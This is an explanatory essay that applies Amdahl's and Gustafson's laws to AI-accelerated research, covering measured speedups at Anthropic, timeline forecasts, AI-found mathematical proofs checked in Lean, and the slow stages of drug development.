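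The researchers disagreed most about whether better thinking could get more out of each experiment. One thought competent people already choose experiments nearly as well as anyone could, partly because the results are noisy. Another thought a few experiments are far more useful than the rest, and that the copies might pick more of those. Small experiments need little computing power, but some methods work only in large models. Training on human ratings, for example, improved GPT-3 and GPT-4 but might have done nothing for GPT-1 or GPT-2.

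Researcher 4 expected the first three years' worth of progress to take less than four months, a speedup of 10, but ten years' worth to take three or four years. After the easy gains, progress would run at only two to three times the original pace. Forethought found the five researchers through its own contacts and interviewed them in March 2024, when AI could do much less of their work than it can now. Their answers are most useful as a record of how much informed people disagreed.

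### Four times the output

By 2026, people could argue about measurements as well as hypothetical companies. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its model Claude Mythos Preview reported that the company's staff had become about four times as productive. The figure came from a poll of 130 people on its research teams. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with the model as without any AI.

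Greenblatt doubted that this meant the company was working four times as fast. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* distinguishes several meanings of "productivity", such as how much longer last week's work would have taken without AI, or how many extra employees would be as useful as the AI. Greenblatt prefers to measure "serial labour acceleration", which is how many times faster everyone would have to do everything, including meetings and thinking, for the company to be as well off without AI. Greenblatt's best guess for this figure was about 1.55.

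Both figures could accurately describe the same office. Suppose a programmer spends 20 hours a week on code and 20 on other things, and AI makes coding ten times faster. The same work now takes 22 hours instead of 40, which is an Amdahl fixed-size speedup of 1.8. If the programmer still codes for 20 hours a week, the week's output would have taken 220 hours without AI instead of 40, which is a Gustafson scaled speedup of 5.5. A programmer who is asked how much more they produce is likely to give a figure close to the scaled speedup, even if much of the extra code has little value.

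Even a true fourfold gain in labour would not make AI progress four times as fast, because labour is only one input. Greenblatt's rough formula for progress in algorithms is

speed of algorithmic progress = L^0.55 × C^0.45,

where L is serial labour acceleration and C is the growth in computing power for experiments. With L = 4 and C = 1, algorithms improve about 2.15 times as fast. Greenblatt attributes two-thirds of AI progress to algorithms and the rest to larger training runs, which extra labour does not affect. Overall progress is then about 1.75 times as fast. The exponents are guesses. If labour's exponent were 0.3 or 0.7, both of which Greenblatt finds somewhat plausible, the answer would be 1.3 or 2.1. A similar calculation in *My picture of the present in AI* (2026) turns a 1.6-fold speedup in engineering into only 1.15 to 1.2 for overall progress.

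The definition mattered because Anthropic treats a doubling of overall progress as a sign of danger. It argued in its system card that a doubling would require about a 40-fold gain, roughly ten times what it had observed. Under Greenblatt's formula, a 5.3-fold gain would be enough, and a 40-fold gain would make overall progress more than five times as fast. If staff were working four times as fast in the strict sense, the company was already close to a doubling. Greenblatt would then have expected AI to match human AI researchers in about two and a half years instead of five.

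The poll could not settle this. In May, METR (2026) criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey for its small sample, coarse questions and framing, and noted that accurate answers to such surveys are hard to get.

### The estimate of November 2026

A better measurement came in the autumn from a small METR team that had spent 11 weeks inside Anthropic, examining data on released and unreleased models and interviewing about 15 employees (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). The team estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. They were confident that faster growth in computing power for training was not the reason, and tentatively credited AI with about 80% of the current acceleration.

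The estimate is uncertain, ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and it drops to 1.4 if models from other companies are included. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the team had found most informative. METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration in the next year. This finding matters most for Amdahl's law, but outsiders cannot check it because the analysis of bottlenecks was among the redacted parts, as Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

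The AI Futures Project's *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) uses METR's figures to estimate the part of the speedup due to AI alone, which it puts at a factor of 1.7. Eighty per cent of a doubling is 1.8 if the percentage applies to the extra speed, or 1.74 if it applies to the exponent (2^0.8). By the update's estimate, this is five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario. It is still far below the scenario's first large speedup, the factor of 5 for a superhuman coder. That factor excludes growth in computing power, so it is fairer to compare it with the speedup in algorithms alone, which would be about 2 with Greenblatt's weights.

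The forecasters had moved in the other direction a year before. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put full automation of coding three to five years later than their earlier model had, largely because they now expected less speedup before then. As recently as August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) that their dates had barely changed. At the time, even the boldest version of their model gave less than a 4% chance of a 1.7-fold speedup by November.

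To update their forecast, the forecasters kept the model and discarded every simulated future without a 1.7-fold speedup in November 2026. In the remaining futures, the median date for a superhuman AI researcher was February 2027. Also requiring a 1.2-fold speedup in May 2026 made the forecast later, because it implied slower growth. Simpler methods, such as extending the recent trend in a straight line, gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. All of the forecasters now expect the milestone in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. Because these dates depend on METR's figure, they can't confirm it.

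If progress has doubled mainly because of AI, researchers must have sped up by much more than a factor of two. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, assumes that labour and experiments matter about equally and combine as a geometric mean. For progress to double, algorithms would have to improve two to three times as fast, which would require four to nine times as much labour, the square of that speedup. Because researchers would also use up the easy ideas sooner, the figure rises to perhaps ten. Anthropic's staff informally report a roughly 12-fold gain, three times what they had reported in the spring. If METR is right, progress therefore doubled with a much smaller rise in reported gains than the tenfold rise the April system card had suggested would be necessary.

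Davidson (2026) argues in *Updates from METR report* that the doubling rules out the strictest views about bottlenecks. If half of algorithmic research consisted of experiments that labour could not speed up or replace, then under Amdahl's law algorithms could improve at most twice as fast, and overall progress could be at most 1.67 times as fast using Greenblatt's weights. The estimate of 1.7 is already slightly above that limit. Davidson adds that computing power may still become a bottleneck later, and thinks this was always the more plausible view.

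But the supply of computing power for experiments may not have stayed fixed. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers become faster has good reason to buy them more computing power. METR had ruled out only faster growth in computing power for training. If labour and computing power for experiments both grew 2.5-fold, overall progress would double under Greenblatt's formula, whereas labour alone would have raised it only 1.44-fold. The 1.44-fold figure is under the limit of 1.67 and fits Tadepalli's conclusion that AI's share of the acceleration is below half. On this account, Anthropic's progress doubled because the company eased the bottleneck by adding computing power for experiments, and the strict view that Davidson rejects could still be correct.

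## What mathematics and medicine show so far

Mathematicians can test most of their ideas with paper and a computer, while drug developers have to test theirs on cells, animals and people. If slow physical steps limit how much AI can speed up research, mathematics should have gained far more than medicine, and by the end of 2026 it had. But mathematics also had a slow step, checking proofs, and what happened to that step largely shaped the field's recent history.

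### Four results in one autumn

The most famous of the new results is a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, found it with the company's model Claude and released it on 20 November 2026. He published it as 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof, without an ordinary paper. Williams (2026) notes in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* that this is probably more Lean than people have ever written.

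The other three results came from OpenAI. On 26 October the company announced a proof that quantum Yang–Mills theory, the kind of theory physicists use to describe the strong nuclear force, exists as consistent mathematics in four dimensions. At first only five physicists could read it, according to Lausson (2026) in *OpenAI affirme avoir résolu l'une des plus grandes énigmes de la physique*.

On 24 November OpenAI released a 111-page paper on multiplying matrices, which are tables of numbers. According to Maier (2026) in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*, the paper sets the exponent at 9/4, so multiplying two large n-by-n matrices takes about n^2.25 steps. Many researchers had expected nearly n². OpenAI had published the fast method in October, and Shpilka (2026) had explained it to other researchers by 27 October in *Exposition of OpenAI’s Matrix Multiplication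 in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)*. The November paper adds the proof that no method can do better, and comes with a partial Lean proof.

On the same day, OpenAI disproved the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, which held that a short path of edges joins any two corners of a many-dimensional solid. The mathematician Gil Kalai describes the result in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False* (2026). The disproof also passed Lean's checks, according to the optimisation researcher Sophie Huiberts in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* (2026).

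None of this gives a speedup in Amdahl's sense, because nobody knows how long mathematicians would have needed without AI. The closest baseline is a forecast. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes the AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that a week before the proof, forecasters still expected one in 2035. A proof nine years early is a large surprise, but it doesn't give a ratio of the time needed without AI to the time needed with it.

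### A fast way to check proofs

Finding proofs faster would have helped much less if people still had to check them by hand. Suppose a theorem used to take 24 months to prove and 12 months to referee. If AI finds the proof 100 times faster and refereeing still takes 12 months, the total falls from 36 months to 12.2, a speedup of 2.9. If a computer also checks the proof in a day, the total falls to about eight days, a speedup of about 130.

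The checks on the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis were quick. Sutherland (2026) logged them in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* as they finished, most of them on the day of the release. One independently written checker went through the entire proof in just under 28 minutes, and another took three and a quarter minutes. By the next day dozens of people had compiled the code, according to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), which certifies both the statement and the proof as correct.

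The proof depended on many years of slow human work. It builds on Mathlib, a library of definitions and theorems that Lean's users wrote and vetted, much as AlphaFold depended on decades of solved protein structures. Translating proofs into Lean was also so slow that in 2024 few people would have proposed it as a way to save time. Fermat's Last Theorem was the last entry on a well-known list, begun 20 years ago, of 100 theorems to formalise. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, was still formalising it when an Anthropic model finished first, as he recounts in Xena's *FLT* (2026).

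For a while AI also made the checkers less trustworthy. Models became good at finding bugs, and in 2026 people found several in Lean's kernel, the small program that every proof has to pass. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) describes one response, a new checker that comes with a proof that it cannot accept a false proof. Breitner had only just written it when the Riemann proof appeared, and it was the checker that took three and a quarter minutes to check that proof.

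Many mathematical results are still released without a formal proof check. OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers in October, fewer than half of them with Lean code, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). Three of the papers without Lean code have since been retracted because of a sign error.

### Whether it is the right theorem

A Lean check establishes that an argument is valid, but people still have to check that it proves what its title says. Buzzard's example on Xena is a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false. Lean counts zero as a natural number, so 0³ + 0³ = 0³ is a counterexample. Of the 290 OpenAI theorems that come with Lean code, about 38 have code that doesn't state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI never claimed otherwise.

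For the Riemann hypothesis, this step took almost no work because Mathlib already contained the two-line statement, and experts had vetted it. Alpöge's proof could have been a hundred times longer without adding to what people had to read before trusting it. This is almost exactly Gustafson's condition, since the fast work grew enormously while this piece of slow work did not grow.

The Yang–Mills proof took longer to check because people had to check the definitions too. On 3 November, eight days after the announcement, the five physicists whom OpenAI had let read the proof reported that they were still comparing the Lean definitions with the standard ones in physics and mathematics (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026, *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*). By 12 November they had affirmed the Lean version, according to Linford (2026, *OpenAI's Yang-Mills proof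 makes checking the scarce work*), but the 1,147-page written proof remained unreleased.

On 25 November Douglas and colleagues explained that a computer could check whether the formal proof was valid, but that it was harder to establish whether the theorem was the one OpenAI had announced. The formal theorem that OpenAI offered as a test was slightly too weak to show that the theory was Yang–Mills theory, so the committee wrote stronger tests, which the proof passed. The committee also found that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier work behind the construction.

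Checking took a day for one result and up to 17 days for the other, but the definitions explain only part of the difference. Anyone with a large enough computer could test the Riemann proof, while only five people had the Yang–Mills proof, and they chose to withhold it until they had looked at it. Their choice limited the capacity for checking and caused part of the delay. The committee now thinks physicists should settle such a policy in an open discussion, and has meanwhile released the rest of OpenAI's material without assessing it.

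When theorems need new definitions, the more ambitious ones require more human work. The AI company Axiom has announced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, the basic building blocks of symmetry. The theorem's statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked them all carefully. At 100 lines an hour, checking them would take one expert seven working days. That is little compared with the decades mathematicians spent on the original proof, but checking the definitions for a hundred such theorems would take the same expert almost three years.

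### Proofs that nobody has read

Mathematicians usually want a proof to show that a statement is true and to give them ideas they can use elsewhere. To get those ideas, somebody has to understand the argument. Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that the proof would fill about 60,000 pages. Reading it at 20 pages a day, 250 days a year, would take 12 years.

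| What people want to know | How | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Is every step valid? | Run a fast checker | 3 minutes |
| Is the whole claim sound? | Compile the code, compare statements, run several checkers | 1 day |
| Why is it true? | Read it all at 20 pages a day | 12 years |

The last figure is probably far too high. Alpöge suspects that most of the proof's length is unnecessary, and people can use AI to shorten and explain the argument. Still, the figure shows how much the answer depends on how the job is defined. If the job was to settle the Riemann hypothesis, it is finished and hardly any slow step remains, but if the goal was to learn why the hypothesis holds, human understanding is now the slow step, and it takes longer when the proof is longer.

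The matrix paper offers a smaller example. While working on the exponent, the model also proved that any circuit for testing whether all the items in a list are different must grow faster than the list. Earlier lower bounds of this kind had grown only in proportion to the list, and the question dated from the 1970s. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI's AI Quietly Solved a 1970s Maths Problem* that nobody at OpenAI noticed the result until two outside mathematicians read the paper and pointed it out. They needed less than two weeks, so this is hardly a severe bottleneck, but 722 papers may contain other results that nobody has noticed yet.

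Some of the people who know Lean best worry about producing more formalized mathematics than anyone can use. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) would welcome a large, coordinated effort to put mathematics into Lean, but they are deeply concerned by calls to do it as quickly as possible and think a badly run effort would probably do lasting damage.

Progress has also been less dramatic where AI has mostly extended an existing method. An elliptic curve is a type of equation, and its rank measures how plentiful its fractional solutions are. AI-assisted searches raised the record rank from at least 29 to at least 32 between August and November 2026, using a technique that Noam Elkies pioneered in 2006, according to Quanta Magazine's *Race to find high-ranking curves shows AI's current limits* (2026). That is fast for this problem, but the new curves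 don't settle the question mathematicians care about most, which is whether ranks have any limit. More searching raised the record, but answering that question would need a different kind of idea.

### Thirteen years for a drug

Yudkowsky, as quoted by Mowshowitz, expects the methods behind the Riemann proof to work for "anything you can definitely test". Researchers can test a drug fairly definitely too, but the test takes years.

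A widely used breakdown of drug development comes from *How to improve R&D productivity* (2010), by Paul, Mytelka and colleagues at the drug company Eli Lilly. It estimates how long each stage takes and how many candidates survive it.

| Stage | Years | Candidates that pass |
|---|---|---|
| Finding and refining a molecule | 4.5 | 51% |
| Preclinical tests, largely on cells and animals | 1.0 | 69% |
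| Phase I trials, mainly for safety | 1.5 | 54% |
| Phase II trials, for first signs of benefit | 2.5 | 34% |
| Phase III trials, on large groups | 2.5 | 70% |
| Regulatory review and launch | 1.5 | 91% |

The stages add up to 13.5 years. If AI found the perfect molecule instantly and changed nothing else, nine years would remain, a speedup of 1.5. If the preclinical tests also took no time, eight years would remain, a speedup of 1.7, which is the most that is possible without shortening human trials or review. These figures are averages from 2010, and a drug for a rapidly fatal cancer may move much faster than one for osteoporosis. But even if trials and review took only five of the 13.5 years, the maximum speedup would stay below 3.

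AI has already achieved a good part of that gain, if industry estimates are right. Axios' *How AI is supercharging drug development* reports a survey by the investment bank TD Cowen of 80 drug industry leaders and insiders, which found that AI is cutting preclinical costs and timelines by as much as 70%. Applied to all 5.5 years before human trials, a 70% cut would save almost four years, leaving about 1.7 years of preclinical work and bringing the total down to 9.7, a speedup of 1.4. Making that remaining work ten times faster would be a far larger improvement as a ratio, but it would save only another year and a half, bringing the total to 8.2 years.

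Even this is generous, since 70% is the top of the range and insiders may be optimistic about tools they have paid for. The US government's push to replace animal tests with computer models and human tissue could save more time, but those savings would also come before trials begin. They would bring developers closer to the maximum speedup of 1.7 without raising it.

### Sooner, more often or more successfully

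AI could improve drug development by shortening the time each drug takes, increasing the number of drugs that companies try, or reducing the share that fail. People often conflate these three improvements, but Amdahl's law deals only with the first. The table shows the effect of each change alone, starting from an industry that puts 100 drugs a year into trials and gets ten approved.

| Change | Years per drug | Drugs entering trials each year | Success rate | Approvals each year |
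|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.5 | 100 | 10% | 10 |
| Work before trials takes 70% less time | 9.7 | 100 | 10% | 10 |
| 10% more programmes | 13.5 | 110 | 10% | 11 |
| Failure rate falls from 90% to 80% | 13.5 | 100 | 20% | 20 |
| All three | 9.7 | 110 | 20% | 22 |

Faster development brings each drug to patients almost four years earlier. Once that shift has passed through the pipeline, though, the number of approvals per year is the same as before, unless companies use the saved time to start more programmes. TD Cowen's respondents expect only a modest increase in programmes. Axios reports that the number of new programmes could grow by more than 10% in three to five years.

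The failure rate matters more than either. About nine in ten drugs now fail in trials, so if one more in ten succeeded, the number of new medicines would double. That would be the largest gain in the table, but no version of Amdahl's formula accounts for it.

AI has not yet shown that it can do this. By July 2026, the US Food and Drug Administration had approved no AI-discovered drugs. Some investors predicted in Axios that failure rates would stay near 90% unless developers better account for differences in how people respond to a drug. The lack of approvals alone is weak evidence either way, because a molecule that entered trials in 2020 would, at the usual pace, reach the market in about 2028.

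Jayatunga, Ayers and colleagues (2024) found in *How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?* that 80 to 90% of AI-discovered molecules had passed phase I trials, well above the usual rate, but only about 40% had passed phase II, close to the usual rate. These results are consistent with AI helping chemists make molecules that are safe and behave well in the body, but not yet helping biologists pick the right target for a disease. The sample was small, especially in phase II, and companies may have begun with targets they already understood.

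Better results in phase I alone would still be worth having. If 85% of drugs passed phase I instead of 54%, and the later stages kept the rates Paul and colleagues estimated, the share of drugs that get from first trial to market would rise from 12% to 18%. But companies would also spend more money on phase II trials of drugs that fail there.

### Working back from an observed speedup

All these ceilings start from an assumed share of slow work. It is also possible to start from the speedup that people observe and work out the share. Alan Karp, who had offered $100 for a 200-fold speedup, proposed this with Horace Flatt in *Measuring Parallel Processor Performance* (1990). They solved Amdahl's formula for the serial fraction. If the accelerated steps go N times faster and the whole job goes S times faster, the unaccelerated share is

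e = (1/S − 1/N) / (1 − 1/N).

Suppose AI makes certain tasks 30 times faster (N = 30) and whole projects twice as fast (S = 2). Then the share of the old project time that did not speed up is e = (0.500 − 0.033)/0.967, or about 0.48. When S is much smaller than N, the exact value of N has little effect on e, which would be 0.44 with N = 10 and 0.50 with N = 300. A good estimate therefore depends mostly on measuring how much faster whole projects have become.

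Karp and Flatt's measure is most useful when an engineer repeats it with more and more processors. If e stays the same, the program does have a serial part of that size. If e rises, something else is growing, usually the time that processors spend coordinating. A research manager could repeat the measurement with successive generations of AI. A rising e would suggest that checking or queues were reducing the gains.

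The measure can easily give a wrong answer when S does not compare the same work before and after. In the next table's example, half the project is slow steps and AI makes the other half 30 times faster, so the correct answer is 0.50.

| What happens | Speedup someone reports | e |
|---|---|---|
| The same project, correctly measured | 1.9 | 0.50 |
| People answer only about the tasks that sped up | 30 | 0 |
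| People do ten times as much thinking and count it all | 8.3 | 0.09 |
| New checks make the slow steps 50% longer | 1.3 | 0.76 |
| AI halves the number of experiments needed | 3.8 | 0.24 |

Surveys are prone to the mistake in the second row, because people remember an afternoon's work that took five minutes better than a week spent waiting for a permit. The mistake in the third row is again to confuse Amdahl's measure with Gustafson's. The figure of 0.09 is correct for the enlarged project, in which slow steps make up one part in eleven, but it doesn't show how fast the original project could have been finished. In the last two rows, AI has changed the slow steps themselves, so e reflects both their original share and that change.

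Sometimes e comes out negative, which is impossible for a share of time. In the Meta experiment with agents that enter machine-learning competitions, four agents took three hours to reach the score that one agent reached in 24. That is a speedup of 8 from 4 agents, which gives an e of −0.17. The four agents therefore cannot have done the same work as the single agent. They shared what they learned and probably needed fewer attempts.

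Mathematics and medicine still lack numbers that the measure needs. S can't be calculated for the Riemann hypothesis, because there is no earlier solution time to divide by. Medicine has a rough N of up to 3.3 for the work before trials, but no measured S, because no AI-discovered drug has gone all the way to US approval. The calculated speedup of 1.4 can't replace a measured one, because it was derived from the 59% share for trials and review, and putting it into the formula only gives that share back. A drug whose discovery began in 2024 would reach the market in about 2033 if it took 9.7 years, so a real measurement is a long way off. Scientists in general have reported some figures. The survey by Codreanu and colleagues implies a speedup of about 1.2, which would make e about 0.8 if AI had made the tasks it helps with ten times faster.

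### Which law fits which field

Gustafson's law describes recent mathematics better than Amdahl's, at least for problems that are already stated precisely. Mathematicians using AI have attempted proofs larger than anyone would have tried before, while the human work of checking a two-line statement has stayed the same. Duraisamy's tenfold limit for pure mathematics looks too low for such problems, but nobody can say by how much without an earlier time to compare. Gustafson's law fits less well when people need to understand the proof, because that work grows with the proof's length. The law also assumes that a job's value grows in proportion to its size, which is clearly false when whoever produced the proof thinks most of it was unnecessary.

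Both laws take the slow step as given, but in mathematics a computer replaced that step, which was refereeing. Neither law covers this change, which probably mattered most. If each of these proofs had needed a year of refereeing, the results of autumn 2026 would still be under review, and mathematics would look much more like medicine.

Amdahl's law fits drug development well so far. AI has sped up the work before human trials, but total development time has fallen by much less. Companies are also trying more drugs, but each new candidate needs its own volunteers and years of follow-up, so the slow work grows along with the fast work. Testing ten times as many drugs would require about ten times as many volunteers.
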